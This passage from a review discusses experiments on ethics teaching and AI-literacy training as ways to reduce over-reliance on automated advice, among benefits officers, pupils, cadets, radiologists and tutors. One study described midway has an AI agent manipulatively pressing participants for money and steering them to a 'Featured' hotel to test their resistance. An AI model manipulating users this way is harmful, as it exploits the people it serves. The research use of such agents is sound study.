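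In reflections from 70 students, 53 said discussion had not changed their minds and 14 said it had. None of the students who said discussion improved their reasoning and arguments had changed their minds, compared with 54% of those who emphasised hearing other perspectives. Wiese and Magana conclude that students used reasoning to defend their position rather than to look for the truth. Asking students to commit to a gut reaction may have encouraged this. The dilemma also had no agreed answer, so students who kept their first view were not necessarily making a mistake.

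This kind of practice could improve or worsen how people use automated advice. A caseworker who is used to defending her first judgement may be harder for a machine to mislead, but also harder to correct if that judgement is prejudiced.

### Reading a code of ethics

The best experiment on decisions tested the effect of reading a short code of ethics, a much smaller intervention than a course. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to read a short version of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told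 the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Each participant then decided what to do in 11 situations, several adapted from questions developers had posted online. In each case they could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any decision, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who seemed not to have read the material properly did not change this result.

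One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Nearly all the professionals had said that ethical behaviour is important for success in an organisation, so agreeing with that principle did not determine what they would do.

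The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With this many professionals, it was likely to detect a difference in any one situation only if the code changed the answers of about a quarter of them. It also compared the code with a general reminder about ethics and measured what people said they would do. The result is good evidence that handing employees a document is unlikely to change much, but it does not show that weeks of practice with difficult cases would fail.

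McNamara and colleagues also noticed that 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards about news stories. None of those 19 would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such stories may care more about ethics to begin with, so this doesn't show that teaching the story would have changed anyone's answer. It does give some support to teaching with real cases, like Amazon's.

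### Designers and users need different skills

Most of these courses prepare students to build software. Kopec and colleagues used statements about technology design, and Ramachandran and colleagues teach students about bias so that they will build fairer systems. This work is valuable because one good design decision can protect thousands of people, but it doesn't teach students when to overrule a finished system.

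A designer who finds that a hiring model disadvantages women can retrain it and check the results across all applicants. A recruiter sees one application at a time and usually cannot change the model. If the model has rejected 50 women, ten of whom were good candidates, a recruiter who knows about the bias still does not know which ten were good. If she overrules every rejection, she will also advance 40 weak candidates. She has to read the applications, recognise the good ones, and explain to her manager why she departed from the score.

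Venerina and colleagues cite research suggesting that people conform to AI partly because they dislike contradicting a system that appears to reason. Students who adjust a model in class get little practice at contradicting it, because they control it.

Courses for designers teach some things that users need. Knowing how biased data lead to biased scores may help a recruiter decide which applications to read closely. One of the Northeastern modules covered moral reasons for rejecting software that predicts perfectly. Students discussed whether society should use such software, which is different from deciding whether to follow its recommendation on the screen.

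### The missing experiment

Researchers would need invented cases to test more than a session on a single rule, so that they know in advance which recommendations are wrong. They could randomly assign trainee benefits officers to either a term of discussing cases about fairness, hardship and responsibility or an equally long and well-taught course on something else, such as interviewing. The second course would serve as a control, because any engaging course might make people work more carefully for a while.

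The researchers should also separate the effect of ethics teaching from that of AI literacy. They could randomly assign half of each group to an extra session on how the agency's software fails, and the other half to an unrelated session. They could then see whether ethics teaching helps by itself or only when officers also understand the software.

After the courses, each officer would decide 60 cases, each with a recommendation from a program. In 40 cases the recommendation would be sound. In ten it would rest on a factual error that the file reveals, such as a bank deposit counted twice. In the last ten, the facts would be right but the recommendation would be unjust, such as to stop a family's rent money over a trivial mistake on a form. Before the experiment, the researchers would show possible cases to claimants, experienced officers and ethicists, and keep only those on which nearly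 everyone agreed.

If the ethics course taught discernment, its students would reject more of the unjust recommendations than the control group but no more of the sound ones. If they rejected more of both, the course would have made them more suspicious of recommendations in general. If they caught more factual errors but no more injustices, that would suggest the course had made them more diligent without improving their moral judgement. The computer could record which documents each officer opened, to help explain the result.

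Moral questions with no agreed answer would need a separate test, in which researchers could randomly vary whether the advice is for or against an action, as Krügel and colleagues did. Krügel's team analysed only participants who could later identify the adviser and the advice, but a study of a course's effects should include everyone, because the teaching might affect how closely people pay attention.

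They could also let officers decide whether to use the program at all. Park and colleagues gave participants this choice, but only in hypothetical tasks, where turning down help created no extra work. Here, an officer who declined would have to work through the file alone, so her choice would be better evidence of her willingness to delegate.

The officers would need to repeat the task with new cases about six months later. Ideally, the researchers would present this as a trial of the software and explain its real purpose afterwards, because officers who connect it with the ethics course may behave as they think their teachers want. Haughey and colleagues also call for long-term studies of whether what students gain in class affects their later decisions.

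The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3, about the average for business ethics courses, researchers would need roughly 175 people in each group. That average comes mainly from questionnaires, so the effect on decisions could well be smaller. People in the same class also influence one another, judging by the very different pledge rates in the meat experiment. With classes of 20 and even a slight similarity between classmates (a correlation of 0.05), the number needed rises to 175 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 340 per group. If 30% of officers missed the follow-up, the researchers would have to start with nearly 1,000 people in total, more than in Toronto's comparison and many times more than at Duke. An agency that trains several hundred officers a year could reach that number over a few intakes.

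## What training about AI errors does to reliance

Psychologists have run experiments on AI literacy that are fairly similar to the one still missing for ethics teaching. They teach or warn some participants about AI's mistakes, then give everyone a task with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong. Some experiments count how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. A short lesson for school pupils mainly made them reject more good advice. A one-sentence warning worked in one experiment but failed when the same researchers tried it again. Longer practical sessions look more promising, but their results are harder to interpret.

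### A four-minute lesson on ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 to read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The lesson took about four minutes and left out ethics, which other guidelines cover.

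Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with a solution from ChatGPT. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. The wrong ones looked plausible at first, but a careful reader could find the mistake. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams and still named the heaviest object. More than half of the pupils (19 of 36) accepted its answer.

Pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions overall. Those who had read the lesson accepted 49%, compared with 56% for those who had not read it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the lesson did make pupils reject more of the correct solutions. Those who had read it rejected 37%, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (d = 0.78).

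The study was too small to rule out an effect of the lesson on over-reliance. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This removed careless readers from only one group, which probably made the lesson look slightly more effective than it was.

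Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too, but the figures fit a general aversion reasonably well. On average, pupils who had read the lesson accepted about one fewer of the eight solutions. About 70% of this drop came from correct solutions and 30% from wrong ones, and with so few pupils, the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

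Many pupils probably couldn't tell which of ChatGPT's solutions were right. When they rejected a wrong one, they had to choose among four other answers, and they chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Pupils who took longer to decide tended to reject more solutions, both wrong and right.

Rejecting correct recommendations would do more damage in most workplaces, where a system is right much more than half the time. If a program made 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 were right, someone with the untaught pupils' error rates would make about 74 correct decisions, compared with about 61 for someone with the taught pupils' error rates.

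### One-sentence warnings in a medical task

A much shorter intervention did better in some of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether dark or light cells were more common in the picture. Participants first practised with feedback, and the researchers excluded those who could not learn the rule.

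An AI then labelled 60 pictures as positive or negative, 50 of them correctly. The ten it got wrong all had cells mixed in the same 60-to-40 ratio. Participants saw each label together with its picture, so they could check the AI by looking. Afterwards, they classified another 25 pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. A third group received no figure. The second experiment, with 198 adults recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third repeated this warning with 243 new participants and added a group that received no help from the AI.

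There were only two possible labels, so participants who mislabelled a picture that the AI had labelled correctly were rejecting correct advice. The table averages these errors over the five kinds of picture that the AI got right. It uses the "20% wrong" group for the first experiment.

| Experiment | Wrong advice followed, untaught or unwarned | Wrong advice followed, taught or warned | Right advice rejected, untaught or unwarned | Right advice rejected, taught or warned |
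|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 56% | 49% | 19% | 37% |
| Vicente and Matute, first | 29% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | 30% | 17% | 1% | 1–2% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | 35% | 32% | 1% | 1% |

The warnings in the first two experiments reduced over-reliance by about half and had almost no downside. In the first experiment, the difference was significant only during the second half of the assisted pictures, when unwarned students had begun to follow the AI more. Students who heard that the AI was 80% correct received the same information as the "20% wrong" group, but in more reassuring words. They followed 20% of the AI's wrong labels and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

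In the third experiment, the warning that had worked in the second made no significant difference while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, warned participants followed about 24% of the wrong labels and unwarned participants about 32%. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same pictures, so even warned participants made many mistakes with the AI that they would not have made alone.

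Vicente and Matute think the warning still protected people from learning the AI's bias. After the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without a warning made errors on 24% of the critical pictures, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for those who had never used it. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the warning helped.

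The warnings may have told people little they didn't already know. In the first experiment, students who received no figure put the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true rate of 17% than the other groups' guesses. In the third, 81% of unwarned users and 85% of warned users said they had noticed errors. A person can know that a system makes mistakes, and even notice some, but still follow it on the next picture. Where the warnings worked, they may have done so by making people more willing to act on what they saw.

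### Warnings that people did not follow

Older research also suggests that a warning can reduce some errors but not others. In Skitka's work, telling people to verify every directive reduced commission errors but had no clear effect on omission errors. When the system fails to make a recommendation, people who follow that instruction have nothing to verify.

In the prescribing experiment described earlier, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) also warned all the medical students that the software's alerts were very accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. The students could open a standard drug reference from inside the program, and the researchers told them to trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

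Even so, they missed 78% of the dangerous prescriptions that the software failed to flag, and left out a safe medicine after 64% of its false alarms.

Since Lyell and colleagues warned everyone, we can't tell how many more errors the students would have made without the warning. But the results show that people who have been told to check, and are able to, may still make many errors. The students had watched an introductory video of the alerts working correctly but had not seen the software miss a dangerous prescription. Such an example might have made the warning more concrete.

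Some people follow wrong advice from an automated system even after checking it. Lyell and colleagues cite studies from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, in which participants did this after looking at all the information that contradicted the advice. Teaching these participants to open the right document would have improved their habits but not their decisions.

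Encouraging general distrust may even be harmful. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

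Trainers could instead let people see an AI fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw errors early became less inclined to follow an AI's advice. In their own experiment, they kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten pictures so that a bad first impression would not obscure the effect of the warnings. But seeing errors can also put people off a good system, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments, so this approach carries the same risk as the Estonian lesson.

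Training would probably be more useful if it showed when a system fails and when it doesn't. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks in which AI is reliable and outperforms people. They cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text significantly reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others. A benefits officer, for example, might learn that the fraud program does not read employers' letters.

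### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils at a French school, mostly aged 13 to 15, a longer and more practical lesson. In a two-hour workshop, the pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. They then practised in small groups. For each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation.

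Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each used a chatbot to work on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed, and the other three left out something important and tended to produce poor answers. The researchers did not tell the pupils about this difference.

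| Outcome | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 21% | 26% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Workshop pupils used fewer poor prompts and were much more likely to keep questioning the chatbot after using one. Their judgements about whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which suggests they were better at recognising poor answers. They also rejected slightly more good prompts, but this difference could be due to chance.

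The first two rows resemble over-reliance and under-reliance but differ from them, because a suggested prompt is a question to put to a machine, and a pupil who accepts a poor one can still reject the answer. The workshop may have made pupils more reluctant to accept any suggestion, rather than more selective. A direct test did not find that it affected the use of poor prompts more than the use of good ones (p = 0.23).

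However, there is some evidence that the pupils gained a skill. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their final answers scored about four points lower than when they had kept it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop, presumably because they knew what a replacement had to include. Needlessly rejecting a machine's suggestion does little harm when the person can do the work without it.

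Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers did not measure pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less able or less motivated than the others, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective. The analysis also treated pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and habits. The results are promising but provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial of the same size would.

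Questionnaires would not have detected most of the change, because the workshop had little effect on what pupils said about AI. Neither their views of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted how well they did.

### Playing the part of a language model

The training experiment closest to moral advice concerns persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults to watch a video about the history of AI or complete an interactive tutorial called LLMimic. The final analysis included 274 people. In the roughly 15-minute tutorial, the user plays a language model in training, first guessing the next word in a text, then imitating sample answers, and then choosing which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. The exercises include examples of manipulative text and show how a model can appeal to emotion or tailor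 a message to its reader.

Participants then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. It asked some for a donation to the charity Save the Children, pressed others for money without naming a cause, and steered the rest towards a "Featured" hotel. No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to behave as if the situation were real.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so the percentage persuaded fell by less. For example, if the agent would have persuaded half the people who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of those who took the tutorial. The result was only just statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of 4% to 65%.

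Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Resistance is useful against a fraudulent agent, but less clearly so against one raising money for children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, though they find some signs of discernment in the amounts people agreed to pay. Among those who gave to the charity, tutorial users gave more on average than video watchers ($72 against $63). Among those who paid the agent with no cause, tutorial users paid less ($43 against $61). But the tutorial may have changed who agreed to pay, so these averages may compare different kinds of people.

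The researchers could not establish how the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict whether the agent persuaded them. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so it cannot explain the difference. The tutorial may have made people more alert because it was interactive, or the examples of manipulation might have worked just as well without the role-play. Comparing it with an equally interactive tutorial on another subject would help separate these explanations.

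### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and this makes it difficult to attribute their results to any one feature of the teaching.

| Study | Random assignment | Teaching | Practice | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Yes | Four-minute text | None | None |
| Vicente and Matute | Yes | One-sentence warning | The diagnostic task, with feedback | None |
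| Fan and colleagues | Yes | 15-minute tutorial | Playing a model in training | Minutes |
| Clerc and colleagues | No | Two-hour workshop | Judging answers and improving prompts | Two days |

The length of a lesson explains little by itself. One sentence about the AI's error rate had a larger effect on over-reliance than four minutes of reading about ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru's own lesson was almost as long, but it increased under-reliance.

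Active practice is a more plausible explanation. Clerc's pupils and Fan's participants did more than read, and both studies had broadly favourable results. But these were also the two longest interventions, and neither study measured how often people accepted an answer that was known to be wrong. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would need to teach two groups the same material and let only one practise.

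Specific warnings may also help, although the evidence is mixed. Vicente and Matute gave people the AI's exact error rate in their first experiment and a general warning in their second, and the two reduced over-reliance by similar amounts. Neither identified which pictures the AI would get wrong. A warning that did would probably help more, but trainers can give one only if they know a system's weaknesses.

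Most of the experiments tested people within minutes of the training, so they don't show how long the effects last. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, which is still far too short to show whether officers would remember a lesson a year later.

Whether people still accept correct advice after learning about AI errors seems to depend mostly on whether they can judge it for themselves. The diagnostic task was easy enough that people rarely made mistakes without the AI. Warned participants who looked more carefully could see that the AI was right about most pictures, so under-reliance stayed between 1% and 2%. The Estonian pupils found their puzzles much harder. The lesson gave them a reason to doubt ChatGPT but did not help them solve the puzzles, and they rejected many correct solutions.

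This is only a likely explanation, because the experiments being compared differ in many other respects. Suspicion does less harm when people can check the advice, but they also have to check it, and the explanation doesn't show why people follow wrong advice that they could check. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants followed about a third of the wrong labels, even though people without the AI classified 96% of the same pictures correctly. Lyell's students also followed wrong advice, although they could open a reliable reference with one click.

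Studies of people who already know more about AI have mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less over-reliance and under-reliance. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that more AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance by more than other users did. Knowledge may improve some judgements while making people too confident in them. In both studies, the people who knew more about AI may also have differed in education or interests, so their knowledge may not have caused the results.

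Timing may also matter. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly assigned 342 Chinese undergraduates to work alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a short prompt to reflect. The prompt appeared after the conversation with ChatGPT and just before the final answer. It reduced the acceptance of wrong advice from 62.4% to 39.7%, and Ren reports that students did not reject ChatGPT's advice indiscriminately.

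That is a larger fall than the Estonian lesson produced, although the tasks were different and Ren did not give anyone the same prompt in advance. One possible reason is that students did not have to remember the advice or recognise when to use it, as they would after a lesson taught beforehand. Even if the prompt works well, that does not show that students would reflect without it.

### What ethics teaching can and cannot supply

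An ethics course usually teaches even less than these lessons about when a system is likely to err. It may teach a benefits officer that automated recommendations can be unfair, a general warning like the one in Vicente and Matute's experiments. It would not teach her that the program ignores letters from employers or counts some deposits twice. The experiments suggest that she might remember the warning but follow the program anyway, or that she might reject sound recommendations because she cannot tell them from unsound ones.

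The second problem may be less serious for moral errors that are easy to check. The officer can find out whether a claimant has had a chance to explain, whether anyone has considered the effect on her children, and whether the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake. A course could have officers practise these checks on closed cases and tell them what they missed, much as Vicente and Matute's participants practised with feedback before they encountered the AI. Teachers can give such feedback only on cases where people widely agree on what went wrong.

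Harder moral questions may be more like some other pictures in the same experiments, which had exactly equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no correct label. Participants saw these after the AI was off. In the first experiment, students who had been told nothing about errors classified 54% of these pictures in the direction of the AI's earlier bias, while students who had been told that 20% of its advice was wrong classified 45% that way. In the second, the figures were 66% without a warning and 59% with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI leaned further towards its bias than people who had not.

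The warnings therefore had no clear effect on the AI's influence when there was no right answer. If moral questions work the same way, an officer who has used a harsh program for months may become harsher in borderline cases, even after a course on its flaws. The comparison is limited because a borderline moral case has reasons on both sides, unlike a picture with equal numbers of cells. Ethics teaching might help officers weigh those reasons, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

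Ethics teaching might also affect how people respond to errors they have already noticed. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants said they had noticed the AI's mistakes, and many still followed some of its wrong labels. They had little reason to resist, since the patients were imaginary. An officer who has thought about what a suspension does to a family might be more willing to act on her doubts. AI literacy training does not aim at this plausible benefit, but the experiment proposed earlier for trainee officers could test for it.

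For now, teaching ethics and AI errors together is easier to justify than relying on ethics education to cover both. In a joint session, officers could learn which documents the fraud program ignores, search closed files for evidence it missed, and discuss how each mistaken suspension harmed the claimant. The files should include plenty of correct flags, because officers who practise only on the program's mistakes may learn to overrule it every time.

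## Whether long professional training protects better

A lesson of a few minutes or hours may be too short to change how people treat a machine's advice. Soldiers, doctors and civil servants train for years, and they learn the duties of their profession along with its techniques. If this makes them harder to mislead, a longer and more practical ethics education might do the same. Several studies have compared trained people with untrained people, or experienced people with beginners. None assigned the long training at random, and that training never consisted of ethics alone.

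### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose only members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more under time pressure.

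In most trials, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. For the five easier pictures, participants could check the recommendation by looking at the picture.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the AI was wrong.

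The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice can only overturn a right answer and the cadets probably started with more right answers. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. If those rates had held in the easier trials, wrong advice would have overturned about one in nine of the cadets' right answers and one in three of the public's.

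Cadets and the public appeared to reject correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. However, people counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree would seem to count as having rejected correct advice.

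The number of trials supports this reading. The cadets made 1,180 decisions about easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The paper analyses 516, so it can have excluded very few trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. If the cadets were right more often to begin with, more of their apparent rejections were really agreements. They may also have been better than the public at accepting correct advice, but the published percentages cannot show this.

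The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer.

### Why education may not explain the difference

Cadets choose to apply and the Army selects them, so they may have differed from the public before training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, when chatbots were much more common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, but three more years of news about chatbots and their mistakes could have changed how people treat AI advice, even on this task.

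The difference in skill is a more serious problem. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% accuracy in practice was barely better than guessing. Someone who can recognise an aircraft's wing shape has more reason to keep her answer when advice contradicts it than someone who is guessing. The cadets may therefore have resisted wrong advice because they were better at identifying aircraft, a skill that ethics courses don't teach.

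The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge and experience of AI, and beliefs about AI. Practice scores also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the skill explanation, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of skill.

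Knowledge of AI doesn't clearly explain the result either. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but the broader measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience did not predict resistance to wrong advice. The cadets may have been more motivated because they could expect to use such systems in combat, or their training in decision-making may have helped. Kahn and colleagues favour the training explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

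One result suggests that the cadets were doing more than ignoring advice. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit for an officer, but it could not improve the cadets' answers here because the researchers had randomly decided which advice was right.

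The task involved no moral question, because participants identified which side an aircraft belonged to but did not decide whether to shoot it down. The cadets' education covered the responsible use of AI along with basic military training and ordinary university subjects, so even if that education were proven to have an effect, this would not show that its ethical content was the cause.

### Other cadets face a moral dilemma

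*Robots in the moral loop* tested moral advice on 62 American military cadets trained in ethical decision-making. For three months, the cadets worked through simulated operations with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. Forty-one cadets, chosen at random, had a robot assistant with a humanlike face, and the other 21 had a human assistant.

The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save every civilian to the reverse. Each cadet chose an option, then read the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. The cadet answered again, read the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and answered a third time.

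The first piece of advice led 30 of the 62 cadets to change their answers, and the proportion was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%). After the second piece of advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers.

Working with the robot for three months may have given it some authority, but many cadets still said they distrusted it on moral questions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." As in the civilian experiments on moral advice, a general distrust of machines did not make the robot less influential than a human.

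The researchers describe the second change as a "moral rebound", in which cadets reasserted their own values. It may also have been a second case of following advice. About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first answer did, and only one cadet's final answer protected them less. If the second piece of advice had only prompted cadets to return to their own views, they would probably have stopped at their original answers. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

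About half the cadets did not change their position after the first piece of advice. Many of them argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. This argument is close to the firm ethical stance that Krügel's team hoped education would provide, and it draws on a principle central to military ethics. The cadets may have learned this principle at their academy or held it before they arrived.

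Together, the two studies suggest that military training helps people resist wrong advice about a fact they can check, but helps much less when an adviser asks them to weigh one value against another. This would make sense if training protects people mainly by giving them the skill to see that the advice is wrong. A cadet can check advice about an aircraft by looking at its tail again, but she has no similar way to check advice about how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth.

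However, the two results measure different things. In the aircraft task, following wrong advice meant switching from a correct answer to the opposite one, whereas in the dilemma, moving one step along a five-point scale counted as a change. That change may have been reasonable, since the advice drew attention to the total number of deaths. The studies also tested different cadets, and no civilians took part in the robot study. Cadets may have been easier to sway on the moral question than on the aircraft task, but still harder to sway on it than untrained people. To find out, researchers would have to give both tasks to cadets and to similar civilians.

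### Experience in reading scans

Medical studies can compare people at different stages of the same career, who differ in fewer ways than cadets and the public do. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were right, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience.

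| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital would see little of this benefit if it compared its staff only on cases where the software was right. Even the most experienced radiologists put more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions in the wrong category. These figures are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in practice, because the fake system made far more mistakes than a real one would and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

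A later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. In some scans, an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, presumably three at each level, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have made a large difference.

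Both studies tested false or misleading suggestions, but experience may protect people less when a system fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the absence of a warning still seems to have affected these working professionals.

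Having the skill to recognise the right answer also does not guarantee acting on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees changed their recommendation to fit it in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly.

Adding AI training to a medical education does not remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive chatbot suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial could not test this because it included no doctors without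 the training.

Any protection from experience may also weaken when people work with AI every day. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The mix of patients may also have changed, so this is only an early sign that trained people can become less vigilant.

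It is also unclear whether experience with moral decisions works like experience with reading scans. Radiologists can often learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether they were right, but a benefits officer may never find out which suspensions were unfair.

### Tutors who kept their own answers

Training can also make people reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning a specific effort rather than just saying "good job". After studying guidelines on effective praise, all participants judged some responses alone and others with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was right 80% of the time.

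The paper's overall figures for over-reliance, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for online workers, include the responses that participants judged without AI. The table separates responses judged with AI from those judged without it, and averages the results across the four versions of the AI advice.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Online workers, no AI | Online workers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
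| Errors on responses the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Errors on responses the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

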